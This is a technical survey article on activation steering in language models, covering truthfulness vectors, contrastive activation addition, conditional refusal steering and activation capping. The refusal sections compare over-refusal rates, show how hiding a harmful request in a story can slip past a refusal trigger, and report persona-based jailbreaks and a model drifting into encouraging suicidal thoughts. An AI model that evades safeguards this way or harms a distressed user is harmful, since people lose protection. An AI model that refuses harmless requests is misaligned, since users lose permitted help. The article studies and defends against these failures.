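Mark Kurzeja and a colleague at Google DeepMind tried steering on Gemini 1.5, a much stronger model than the ones above. They optimised the steering vector directly so that the model preferred the correct option to an incorrect one on 256 TruthfulQA questions. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, this raised multiple-choice accuracy by 16 points. Putting the same 256 questions and their answers in the prompt instead raised it by only 4 points.

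Steering lost its lead when Google updated the model, because the new version was much better at learning from examples. Steering still raised accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but the examples in the prompt now raised it to 95%. A light form of fine-tuning did at least as well as the prompt, and the team ended the project.

The decline was clearer when the model answered in its own words. With the first version, a judge preferred the steered answers 56.6% of the time. With the second, steering made the answers slightly worse, which the researchers confirmed by rating pairs of answers without knowing which one was steered.

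Prompting had already outperformed steering in Li and colleagues' table, so the Gemini result is less of a departure from earlier findings than it looks. Steering still has the practical advantage of adding nothing to the prompt, whereas 256 worked examples make every request longer.

### Truth, caution and style

A difference of means captures everything that differs between the two sets of examples, including style. *Judging by the Cover*, a September 2026 audit, found that 25% of the true answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. If opening with a negation adds some vector g to the hidden state, this difference alone contributes 0.19g to the steering vector. True answers also tend to be longer and more hedged. A simple classifier given only six such features, without the question, could tell true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time.

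The steered answers that Li and colleagues published fit this pattern. When the model was asked who is unambiguously the greatest basketball player of all time, steering changed its answer from Michael Jordan to "There is no single answer to this question." The steered answer is better because the question has a false premise, as many TruthfulQA questions do. But the same tendency makes good answers to plain questions vaguer. When the model was asked whether most Korean women have had plastic surgery, steering changed its answer from a correct no to a statement that there was no reliable data.

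Steering LLaMA with directions found from 5% of the questions raised its score for written answers by 13 points but barely changed its multiple-choice accuracy, from 25.7% to 25.9%. This is another reason to doubt that the model had come to favour true answers generally, since both should then have improved. Multiple-choice accuracy did reach 28.8% with directions from half of the questions and stronger steering.

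Some evidence also suggests that steering affects something closer to truth. Li and colleagues applied the TruthfulQA vectors unchanged to other multiple-choice tests, and accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. The Spanish vocabulary experiment is more convincing because its true and false statements have the same form and are equally hedged. It shows that a direction can change whether a model treats a statement as true, though it doesn't show that the model will write more true statements of its own.

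Newer methods rely less on refusals. *IDEEA* (2026) addresses the problem that a single average direction can push a chat model toward its standard refusal. It groups the hidden states of truthful answers into clusters and chooses a direction for each input, which cut refusals from 31% to 8% without making the answers less truthful. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses control theory to calculate the corrections from a linear approximation of how the layers respond. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the product of truthfulness and informativeness by about 17%, and more than 96% of answers were still informative. Simple vector addition raised the product by 13% and reduced informativeness more. When Zhan and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge written answers from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, *REAL* raised truthfulness only from 76% to 81% but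 informativeness from 23% to 40%, so refusals can't explain the gain in truthfulness there either.

All of these results still depend on TruthfulQA. In its multiple-choice version, several wrong options are often paraphrases of each other, so a model that sees all the options at once can do well by picking the odd one out. The benchmark's creators acknowledged this in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* and released a version with two options per question. Li and colleagues avoided this shortcut by measuring the probability of each answer separately. But the Gemini team concluded that TruthfulQA might not measure truthfulness at all, which makes even the gains from prompting hard to interpret.

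*Judging by the Cover* makes a more direct test possible. It provides a cleaned set of 476 answer pairs, on which the six style features have an AUROC of 0.528, down from 0.715. A steering vector computed from those pairs would contain much less of the difference in style. If it still made a model more accurate on ordinary questions, where the right answer is usually a plain statement, caution would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

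## Steering toward a chosen trait or style

Researchers have steered models to be more or less flattering, patient, cautious or willing to refuse requests. A vector for changing a model's style or character is supposed to capture style, whereas a truthfulness vector is flawed if it mostly captures the style of the true answers.

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a widely used method, adds the average difference in activations between paired examples to the residual stream. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested it on seven behaviours and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The steering vectors reliably shifted the models' preference between two answers, by an average of 12 percentage points. They worked less well when the models wrote freely, and settings that passed checks on three benchmarks could still make a model worse at mathematics.

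### Building and adding the vector

In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues made steering vectors by subtracting the hidden states of contrasting prompts. Later that year, Nina Rimsky and colleagues averaged the difference over many pairs and named the method CAA. Raj's version has six steps:

1. Collect questions with two answers each, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. For sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, Raj used 900 questions to build the vector and 600 more for tuning and testing.
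2. Give the model the question with each answer in turn, and record the hidden state at the answer in every layer. Subtract within each pair and average the differences, which gives one vector per layer.
3. Rescale the vectors for all seven behaviours at a layer to the same length, so that a given strength α is an equally large push for each.
4. Add the vector at one layer at a time, with α = 1 and α = −1, and find the layer where the results differ most. Then try nine strengths from −2 to 2 at that layer and its neighbours, and keep the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions.
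5. Choose the strength that changes the behaviour most without costing too much accuracy on general tests.
6. Add αv to the hidden states at the chosen layer from the point where the model starts its answer.

The best layers were about 35–52% of the way through the two Llama models and Mistral 7B, but 63–70% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B.

Raj measured the behaviour as the probability of the matching answer, using a softmax over only the two options' logits. If the two logits are equal, this probability is 0.5. Raising the matching answer's logit by 0.5 increases the probability to 0.62, and this change is about the size of the average effect.

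In 2025, a team that included researchers at Anthropic automated the writing of contrasting pairs to make what it called persona vectors. The developer supplies only the name and a short description of a trait. A language model then writes pairs of instructions, one to show the trait and one to avoid it, and questions that might bring the trait out. The target model answers the questions under both instructions, and a judge model discards answers that don't follow the instruction they were given. The vector is the difference between the mean hidden states of the two groups of remaining answers.

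### The price of a stronger push

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* warned that steering vectors tend to reduce models' overall performance, often by a large amount, and that many early studies either did not measure this drop or measured it in ways that understated it.

Raj built the measurement into the choice of strength. A setting was allowed only if the accuracy it cost on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks was below a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. Raj then fixed the setting and tested it on new questions. With four models, seven behaviours and two directions, there were 56 cases for each limit:

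| Permitted loss of accuracy | Cases where some steering was allowed | Cases where the behaviour changed and accuracy stayed within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

Most failures at the strictest limit were due to accuracy. The behaviour still changed on new questions in 23 of the 24 cases, but only 9 of them stayed within the limit.

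Some of these failures are probably due to statistical noise. Suppose steering changes 4% of a model's answers to 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The model's true accuracy is unchanged, but the uncertainty in the measured change is about one point either way, so the setting would fail a 1-point limit about half the time. The setting also has to pass on all three benchmarks. Raj acknowledges that the low figure may partly reflect this caution.

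The changes in behaviour depend on the vector's direction. Raj replaced each vector with random vectors of the same length, with vectors built from pairs whose order had been shuffled, and with random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the original did. None had more than a negligible average effect on the behaviour.

The three benchmarks did not catch every kind of damage. Under the 3-point limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, meaning the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 6%. The damage grew with the strength of the steering. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 10 points on average, but Raj used only 64 problems per setting, so the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Accuracy may have fallen more on GSM8K because a worked solution runs to hundreds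 of tokens and one bad step can ruin it, while a multiple-choice answer depends on a single decision.

A strong push can also crowd out what the hidden state already contained. Models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before a layer's attention part or network reads it. If the added vector is at right angles to the hidden state and has η times its length, the original content keeps this fraction of its usual size after rescaling:

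1 / √(1 + η²)

The fraction is 98% for η = 0.2, 71% for η = 1 and 45% for η = 2. Adding a vector turns the hidden state toward the vector's direction and changes the state's length, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* separates these two effects. Some newer methods in the catalogue of *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) only turn the state. Turning alone still reduces the share of the original content, but what later layers add to the stream keeps its usual weight.

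### From two options to free text

Most of these tests offer the model two prepared answers. Raj also had the steered models write their own, on 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, and a judge model scored how strongly each response showed the behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages for the four models were:

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
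| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only trait that steering could both raise and lower as intended. Steering could make the models refuse less but not more, and it increased hallucination even when it was meant to reduce it. A likely reason is that any strong disturbance makes a model more prone to errors, which would hide a small effect of the steering direction itself. Raj did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

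These averages also exclude the worst outputs. With Llama 3.1 8B, 7 of the 24 prompts for reduced refusal and 5 of the 24 for increased hallucination produced text that had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Raj removed those prompts for that model before judging. A test in which the model chooses between two options can't detect this kind of breakdown, because the model never has to finish a text.

Sycophancy vectors also had weaker effects on subjects other than the ones used to build them. Raj built some from questions about language research and others from questions about politics, then tested each on the other subject. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median vector kept 46.5% of that effect on the new one.

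A model's descriptions of itself may not match its behavior, and steering can change one without the other. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four open models with vectors for risk-taking, applying each vector at the same strength during a questionnaire and during a task that involved risk. They compared nine ways to extract the vector and concluded that largely separate directions control the answers and the actions. A questionnaire is therefore not a reliable way to confirm that steering has made an agent more cautious.

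### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

The simplest way to give a model a trait is to prompt for it. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two sizes of Gemma 2. It used lists of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with 144 training examples for each concept. The steered model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its response.

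A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the three with a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. Scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, even though their ordinary average is 1.33. A vector strong enough to put the bridge in every sentence therefore scores 0 if the response ignores the instruction or stops making sense. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on half of the test instructions and scored that strength on the other half.

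Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. The only steering method that came close was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It trains a vector both to make the example responses more probable and to detect the concept. The difference of means did worse, and sparse autoencoder features did worse still. Yet the difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept in text, so this is another case where a direction useful for detecting a property did not control it well.

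The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the difference of means. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, while the negative ones were Gemma's responses to other instructions. The average difference between the groups therefore includes differences between the two models' writing and, for a programming concept, between code and mostly ordinary prose. CAA's matched pairs would remove much of this. Many of the concepts were also topics, and asking a model to mention a bridge is easier than asking it to be less sycophantic.

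In later work, too, training a vector usually worked better than averaging. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) cites several studies in which vectors trained by gradient descent steered better than differences of means and damaged the text less. Kurzeja's experiments on Gemini also used trained vectors, but prompting overtook them once the model got better at learning from examples.

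Steering remains useful where a prompt is easy to override. Wu and colleagues point out that jailbreaks, inputs written to get around a model's instructions, can defeat control by prompting. Someone who can only send text to the model cannot directly remove an added vector, although the text may still counteract its effect.

### Why steering fails on some inputs

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that a vector with a good average effect can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Steering barely changed some behaviours. One explanation is that the pairs used to build the vector give different directions.

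The table shows three small sets of differences between paired hidden states. The last column gives the average cosine similarity with the mean. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

| Set | Differences within the pairs | Mean | Average cosine with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1), (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
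| B | (1, 3), (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 |
| C | (3, 0), (3, 0), (−3, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.33 |

The individual differences are all about equally long, but their mean in sets B and C is only a third as long as in set A. In set B, most of each difference is in the second number, and the second numbers cancel when averaged. Adding (1, 0) therefore supplies only the small part that the pairs share. In set C, the vector pushes two kinds of input weakly in the right direction and a third kind in the wrong direction. Tripling the strength gives the first two exactly the shift they need, but moves the third by (3, 0) when it needs (−3, 0).

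Braun tested this idea on 36 sets of questions with Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences agreed more closely. Steering was also more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models from three families and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

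ratio = (length of the mean difference)² / (total variance of positive examples + total variance of negative examples)

If the mean difference has a length of 3 and each group has a total variance of 9, the ratio is 3² / (9 + 9) = 0.5. Bhattarai and Alhanai compared this ratio with steerability, which they define as the slope of a line fitted to the effect at different strengths. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.82 for each model, and 0.76 for all models together. It barely changed when they controlled for differences between layers or datasets.

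The average cosine with the mean did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82. Cosine doesn't depend on vector length, so the stronger effect of longer vectors can't explain the whole result.

Bhattarai and Alhanai then made artificial hidden states by combining a known true direction with random amounts of other directions. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched the true direction, and hardly at all with how much the directions overlapped. This suggests that a high ratio indicates that averaging has found the right vector. But they built the data on the assumption that the behaviour has a single direction, so the results can't show whether real behaviours do.

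Both predictors take little extra compute because they use only the hidden states that a developer already collects to build the vector. A low value is a reason to look for better pairs, or to divide the inputs into groups and build a vector for each, before trying different steering strengths. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions, so the steered model may still write poor free text when the value is high.

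A vector can also match its pairs well and still fail to affect the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) studied five families of factual concepts in Gemma 2 2B. At layer 15 of 26, a nonlinear classifier could detect all five, but they were not aligned with the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits, and steering had no effect. Steering worked only in late layers, such as layer 22. Raj found that the best layers for traits were much earlier in most models, so a developer can't assume that a layer that works for one kind of concept will work for another.

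### Changing the examples or the model

The choice of examples can change a vector's direction without changing its effect much. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found similarly large differences in direction between methods. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, vectors designed to steer at a single layer were almost at right angles to the vectors used at that layer by methods that steer at all layers. Low similarity between two vectors is therefore weak evidence that they control different things.

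Other choices of text matter more. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analysed how GPT-6 Astra made Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that often got stuck repeating itself, better at mathematics. Astra edited the model's parameters, which Wang and colleagues show is equivalent to steering with a strength that varies with the input. Astra computed the direction from short artificial texts with and without repetition, which worked substantially better than using Qwen's real outputs.

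Cleaner pairs made the direction for judging programs worse, because a real failed attempt is wrong in more ways than an altered copy. Repetition is simpler, so a short artificial text can contain all the defining features of a real loop without the particular mathematics problem that a real output would include.

The token positions used to compute a vector also affect how well it works. The persona vectors paper found that averaging hidden states over response tokens gave more effective vectors than using prompt tokens. Raj instead used the position of the answer in a multiple-choice question, where the two texts may differ by only a letter. No study of CAA described here varied only the position.

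Moving a vector to another model is harder. Hidden states may have different lengths, such as 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5 7B. Even when the lengths match, the numbers have no shared meaning. If one model represents a trait along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), copying the vector changes something unrelated. Raj therefore built new vectors for each model, but the results still varied. Under the 3-point limit, 12 of 14 settings held up on new questions for Qwen but only 8 of 14 for Mistral.

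There is some evidence that a simple conversion could help. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced a hidden state in one model with a converted hidden state from another. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Germany is" normally answers "Berlin". When they replaced its hidden state at "Germany" with another model's hidden state at "France", rotated and multiplied by a constant, it answered "Paris".

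Across 12 models from eight families, the median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when the replacement came from the same model. More flexible conversions rarely did better. In the example above, rotating (1, 0) by 90 degrees gives the (0, 1) that the second model needs. However, Cheng and colleagues replaced whole hidden states for facts rather than adding vectors for traits, so it is unknown whether a sycophancy vector would still work after the same rotation.

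### One vector with four effects

Researchers often explain steering vectors with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in the hidden states. In a November 2026 note, Hewitt tests whether moving further along a direction makes its concept stronger and whether adding two directions combines their concepts, two claims that usually accompany the hypothesis.

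To test the first claim, Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a model toward a different task at each of four strengths, without producing the effects of the other three tasks. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. To test the second claim, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered toward their own task, but whose sum steered toward an unrelated third task. The training raised the probability of the desired responses and penalised other changes to the model's predictions.

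These results may look incompatible with the structure of the residual stream, which is a plain sum. But later layers process the sum with nonlinear functions, so the effects need not add up. A common building block is r(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a hidden state starts at (0, 0), that steering changes it to (x, y), and that three later units respond to x and y as follows:

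| Vector added | Effect 1: r(x − y) | Effect 2: r(y − x) | Effect 3: r(x + y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ = (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each vector has one effect, and their sum has only the third. The same function r can make an effect appear at one strength and disappear at a higher one. For example, r(x − 1) − 2r(x − 2) + r(x − 3) is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 4. The same combination shifted right by 2 is 0 at x = 2 and 1 at x = 4, so doubling the strength would replace one effect with the other. Real models have thousands of such units in each layer, which gives gradient descent many ways to find vectors like Hewitt's.

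The main objection is that these vectors are artificial. Hewitt trained them to behave this way, and a vector computed as a difference of means might not. Hewitt replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. That is a fair challenge to a general theory of how models represent concepts. But a developer with a sycophancy vector from 900 matched pairs has more reason to care how often ordinary vectors behave like this. Hewitt's experiments can't show how often, because they only establish that such vectors exist.

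The effects of ordinary CAA vectors seem roughly linear over the usual range of steering strengths. Bhattarai and Alhanai predicted the slopes of straight-line fits from the training examples, which would be hard if the effects weren't close to linear. But a vector's direction is only loosely related to its effects. Raj steered one behaviour and measured the side effect on another in 1,176 combinations of model, layer and behaviours. The similarity between the two behaviours' vectors had a correlation of 0.29 with the side effect when both kept their signs, but only 0.04 with the size of the side effect.

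Hewitt's result undermines some common shortcuts. Tests at α = 1 don't show what will happen at α = 3, and two vectors that each work alone need a new test before they are used together. A monitor that treats a larger value along a direction as more of a trait also needs tests at those larger values. The result does not affect a vector that a developer has tested at the strength and in the combination the finished system will use. Hewitt does not argue against steering itself, and recommends thorough evaluation instead of relying on the hypothesis.

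### Single neurons as steering vectors

A model also contains many ready-made vectors. The small network in each layer is made up of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is at that token:

network result = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each neuron's activity (a₁, a₂ and so on) changes with the text, but its vector (w₁, w₂ and so on) is fixed. To steer with the first neuron, a developer adds αw₁ regardless of a₁.

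In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic found that single neurons' output vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and estimates of what each neuron contributes to the output. This requires no labelled pairs or training, but someone still has to produce the descriptions and search through them. The neurons were less good at detection, where classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better.

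For steering, what a neuron adds matters more than what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates on texts about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the authorship of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" in both. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

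The model itself adds these vectors while processing ordinary text, which partly answers the question of which vectors are natural. This is consistent with Hewitt, because a neuron's vector can have a clear meaning at the strengths the model normally uses and a different effect when a developer adds it at a much higher strength.

The *Neuron Persona Library* tested very strong pushes on each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B. It pushed each neuron's vector up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. Each push started at 1.25 times the length of a typical hidden state and was reduced in up to three steps if the reply was incoherent. In 34,220 of the 884,736 cases, or about 4%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus in the case of one layer 7 neuron.

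The researchers needed 1,891,603 replies, about a million more than the number of cases. Each case allowed at most three retries, so at least 38% of the first steering attempts must have produced incoherent text. Strong steering also made the results less repeatable. About a third of the replies changed when the researchers ran the same prompt in a different batch, which normally causes only tiny rounding differences.

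## Steering only when a condition is met

A fixed steering vector changes every input, including those where the model already behaved as intended. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, measured the harm this can do. They steered Llama 3 8B Instruct toward the yes-or-no answers that match a given trait, adding vectors at the same three layers for every question. For one trait, the probability of the matching answer rose by an average of 23.8 percentage points on the 47 questions where the model had room to improve. Over all 100 questions, however, the average probability fell from 81.7% to 73.6%. It must therefore have fallen by about 36 points on the other 53 questions, where the model was already at least 99% sure of the matching answer before steering.

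A system can avoid some of this harm by reading the hidden state before changing it:

h' = h + g(h)v

Here g(h) is a steering strength that the system computes afresh from the current hidden state. The methods below differ mainly in their choice of g:

| Method | Steering strength g(h) |
|---|---|
| Fixed vector | Always α |
| Conditional activation steering | α if the hidden state passes a test, otherwise 0 |
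| Activation capping | Just enough to bring the hidden state up to a minimum, otherwise 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra's edit | Proportional to the current activity of chosen neurons |

An on-off rule has only one steering strength to test, but the last two rules can produce many. Hewitt's vector had a different effect at each of four strengths, which is a reason to test the whole range.

### A switch for refusals

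*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAST, a method for making models refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. Applying a refusal vector to every prompt made Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B refuse even to name two countries that use the euro. CAST uses a second vector, the condition vector c, to determine whether to apply the refusal vector. With CAST, the model tried to answer the euro question, but wrongly named the European Union as the first country.

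Lee and colleagues built the refusal vector from 100 ordinary instructions combined with the openings of 100 typical refusals and 100 compliant replies. They built the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, each paired with a random harmless one. Both vectors are first principal components. An automated search then picked the layer and threshold for the condition.

While the model processes a prompt, CAST computes the cosine similarity between the hidden state and its projection onto c, the part of the hidden state that lies along c. If the similarity is above the threshold θ, CAST adds the refusal vector from then on. At some layers the similarity must be below θ instead, and the search also picks which comparison to use. Developers can also combine conditions, for example to refuse both adult content and social stereotypes, or reverse one to refuse everything except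 legal questions.

Suppose that c = (1, 0, 0), the refusal vector times its strength is (0, 0, 4), θ is 0.7, and the model refuses whenever the third number is above 2:

| Request | Hidden state | Similarity | After CAST | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a burglary | (4, 3, 0) | 0.8 | (4, 3, 4) | Refusal |
| Countries that use the euro | (3, 4, 0) | 0.6 | (3, 4, 0) | Answer |

Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen program, and the violent wording gives the prompt a similarity of 0.8 as well. This is a false trigger, and the user doesn't get an answer to a harmless question. If someone hides the burglary request in a short story and the similarity drops to 0.6, the result is a missed trigger, and the model responds without steering. Lowering θ to 0.5 would catch the story but also block the euro question. Raising it to 0.9 would let the model answer the question about the frozen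 program, but it would also let the plain burglary request through. Reducing both kinds of error would require a better condition vector.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, compared CAST with a fixed refusal vector on six models. The table applies their refusal rates for crime-related prompts to 10,000 requests, assuming that 100 of them are harmful:

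| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests refused** | | | |
| No steering | 119 | 59 | 139 |
| Fixed vector | 2,475 | 4,673 | 4,811 |
| CAST | 178 | 59 | 4,811 |
| **Harmful requests answered** | | | |
| No steering | 58 | 75 | 56 |
| Fixed vector | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| CAST | 18 | 59 | 35 |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, CAST works as intended. It causes about 2,300 fewer needless refusals than the fixed vector and lets through three more harmful requests. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it often fails to steer when it should, so the model still answers most harmful requests. On the smallest model, its results match the fixed vector's exactly, which suggests that it steered on nearly every prompt.

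Averaged over all six models, CAST refused 15.5% of harmless prompts and 70.5% of harmful ones, compared with 43.4% and 81.4% for the fixed vector. Kasliwal and colleagues were arguing for their own method, which writes refusal into less than 5% of the model's weights and never refused more than 12.8% of harmless prompts. A developer can't assume that CAST's condition will turn steering on and off correctly, although a more thorough search for thresholds might have improved its results on the smaller models.

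When the switch stays off, the hidden states and the output are the same as they would be without steering. Any loss of ability on ordinary tasks must therefore come from false triggers.

### A floor under the Assistant persona

Steering that is either off or at full strength makes its largest mistakes at the threshold, where a tiny difference in similarity determines whether it is applied. Activation capping avoids this jump. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to keep chat models in their usual role of helpful assistant.

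Three models answered 240 questions in the voices of 275 characters, such as a jester, a consultant and a ghost, and also in their normal voice. The Assistant Axis is the mean hidden state of the normal answers minus the mean for the characters. Steering away from the Assistant end made models more likely to fully adopt an assigned role. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen 3 32B normally gave its name as Qwen, but with steering it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

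Models also drift along this axis without steering. Requests for help with coding or writing kept them close to the Assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

Capping puts a minimum τ on the projection of the hidden state onto the axis. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, the strength is:

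g(h) = max(τ − v·h, 0)

With v = (1, 0) and a floor of τ = 2, the hidden state (5, 3) stays the same. The state (0.5, 3) moves by 1.5 to (2, 3), and (1.9, 3) moves by only 0.1 to the same point. A false trigger just below the floor therefore changes the hidden state very little.

Lu and colleagues tried several floors and groups of layers. Capping a single layer did too little, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, in the middle-to-late part of each model. They then tested capping on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts worked 65–89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, so a model that complied with 70% of the prompts would still comply with about 28%.

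This did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly. That is a much better tradeoff than with most fixed vectors. But Lu and colleagues chose the settings based on how they scored on these tests and then checked them on individual conversations, so the benefit on new jailbreaks could be smaller.

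The tests also leave out role-play that the user wants, the use that capping seems most likely to spoil. The axis measures distance from the Assistant, which is only loosely related to harm. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, so a floor pulls both back toward it, even though the demon gave more harmful answers.

The "normal range" is also loosely defined. Its floor is the 25th percentile of projections in a large set of responses, many of them written in character, and the average Assistant response happens to lie near it. Many ordinary tokens therefore probably fall below the floor and get a small push, which appears harmless on the benchmarks.

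*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors set on English text don't carry over to other languages. In a language where the model's default state lies below the English floor, capping would constantly change normal answers. Where the default state lies far above it, the model could drift a long way before capping took effect. A developer who serves several languages would need to calibrate the floor for each one.

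### An edit that stopped a model from looping

Small reasoning models often repeat the same few lines until they run out of tokens. Qwen3.5-0.8B is an extreme case, with 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, hitting the limit of 32,768 tokens. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the model's mathematics by editing its weights, without gradient-based training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33%. The score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

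Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from Astra's logs:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of it.
2. It took the difference of means, looping minus productive, and scaled it to length 1. This is the loop direction u.
3. In layers 15 and 19, it picked the 64 neurons that added the most along u while the model was looping.
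4. It changed the vector w that each of these neurons adds to the residual stream: new w = w − 6(u·w)u.

Subtracting (u·w)u once would remove the neuron's push toward looping. Subtracting it six times reverses the push and makes it five times as large. Astra found the factor of six by trial and error on practice problems. Removing the push from every neuron in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, tripling the subtraction raised it to 48%, and the final version reached 55%. The same kind of edit along a random direction reached only 12.5% accuracy.

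To see why Wang and colleagues call this steering, recall that each neuron's vector is multiplied by the neuron's activity a before it enters the residual stream. The edit therefore adds this to the stream at every token:

−6 × [a₁(u·w₁) + a₂(u·w₂) + …] × u

The direction u never changes. The strength is a weighted sum of the neurons' current activities, so doubling every activity doubles the strength. Suppose two edited neurons have u·w = 0.5 and u·w = 0.2. During a loop, their activities are 2 and 1, so they added a total of 1.2 along u before the edit, and the edit contributes −7.2. During productive reasoning, their activities are 1.4 and 0.5, so the total before the edit was 0.8, and the edit contributes −4.8.

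That ratio is close to the measured one. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that the edited neurons write 40–56% more along u in looping answers than in finished ones, so finished answers get roughly two-thirds of the push that looping ones get. This is only a soft condition, because a linear rule doesn't switch the steering off when the model is doing well.

### Choosing when to push and in which direction

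In Astra's edit, each neuron's weight in the sum depends only on how much that neuron writes along u, so a neuron that is an excellent sign of looping has almost no effect if it writes almost nothing along u. Wang and colleagues instead trained a "sensing vector", a set of weights not tied to how much each neuron writes along u, to determine how hard to push along the same u, and found that it improved on Astra's edit.

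Barry chose the weights by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. The constraints ask for a push of at least a certain size at tokens deep inside a loop and almost none at tokens well before one. Among the solutions, Barry favoured those that use few neurons. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Edit | Neurons edited per layer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
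|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Astra's | 64 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
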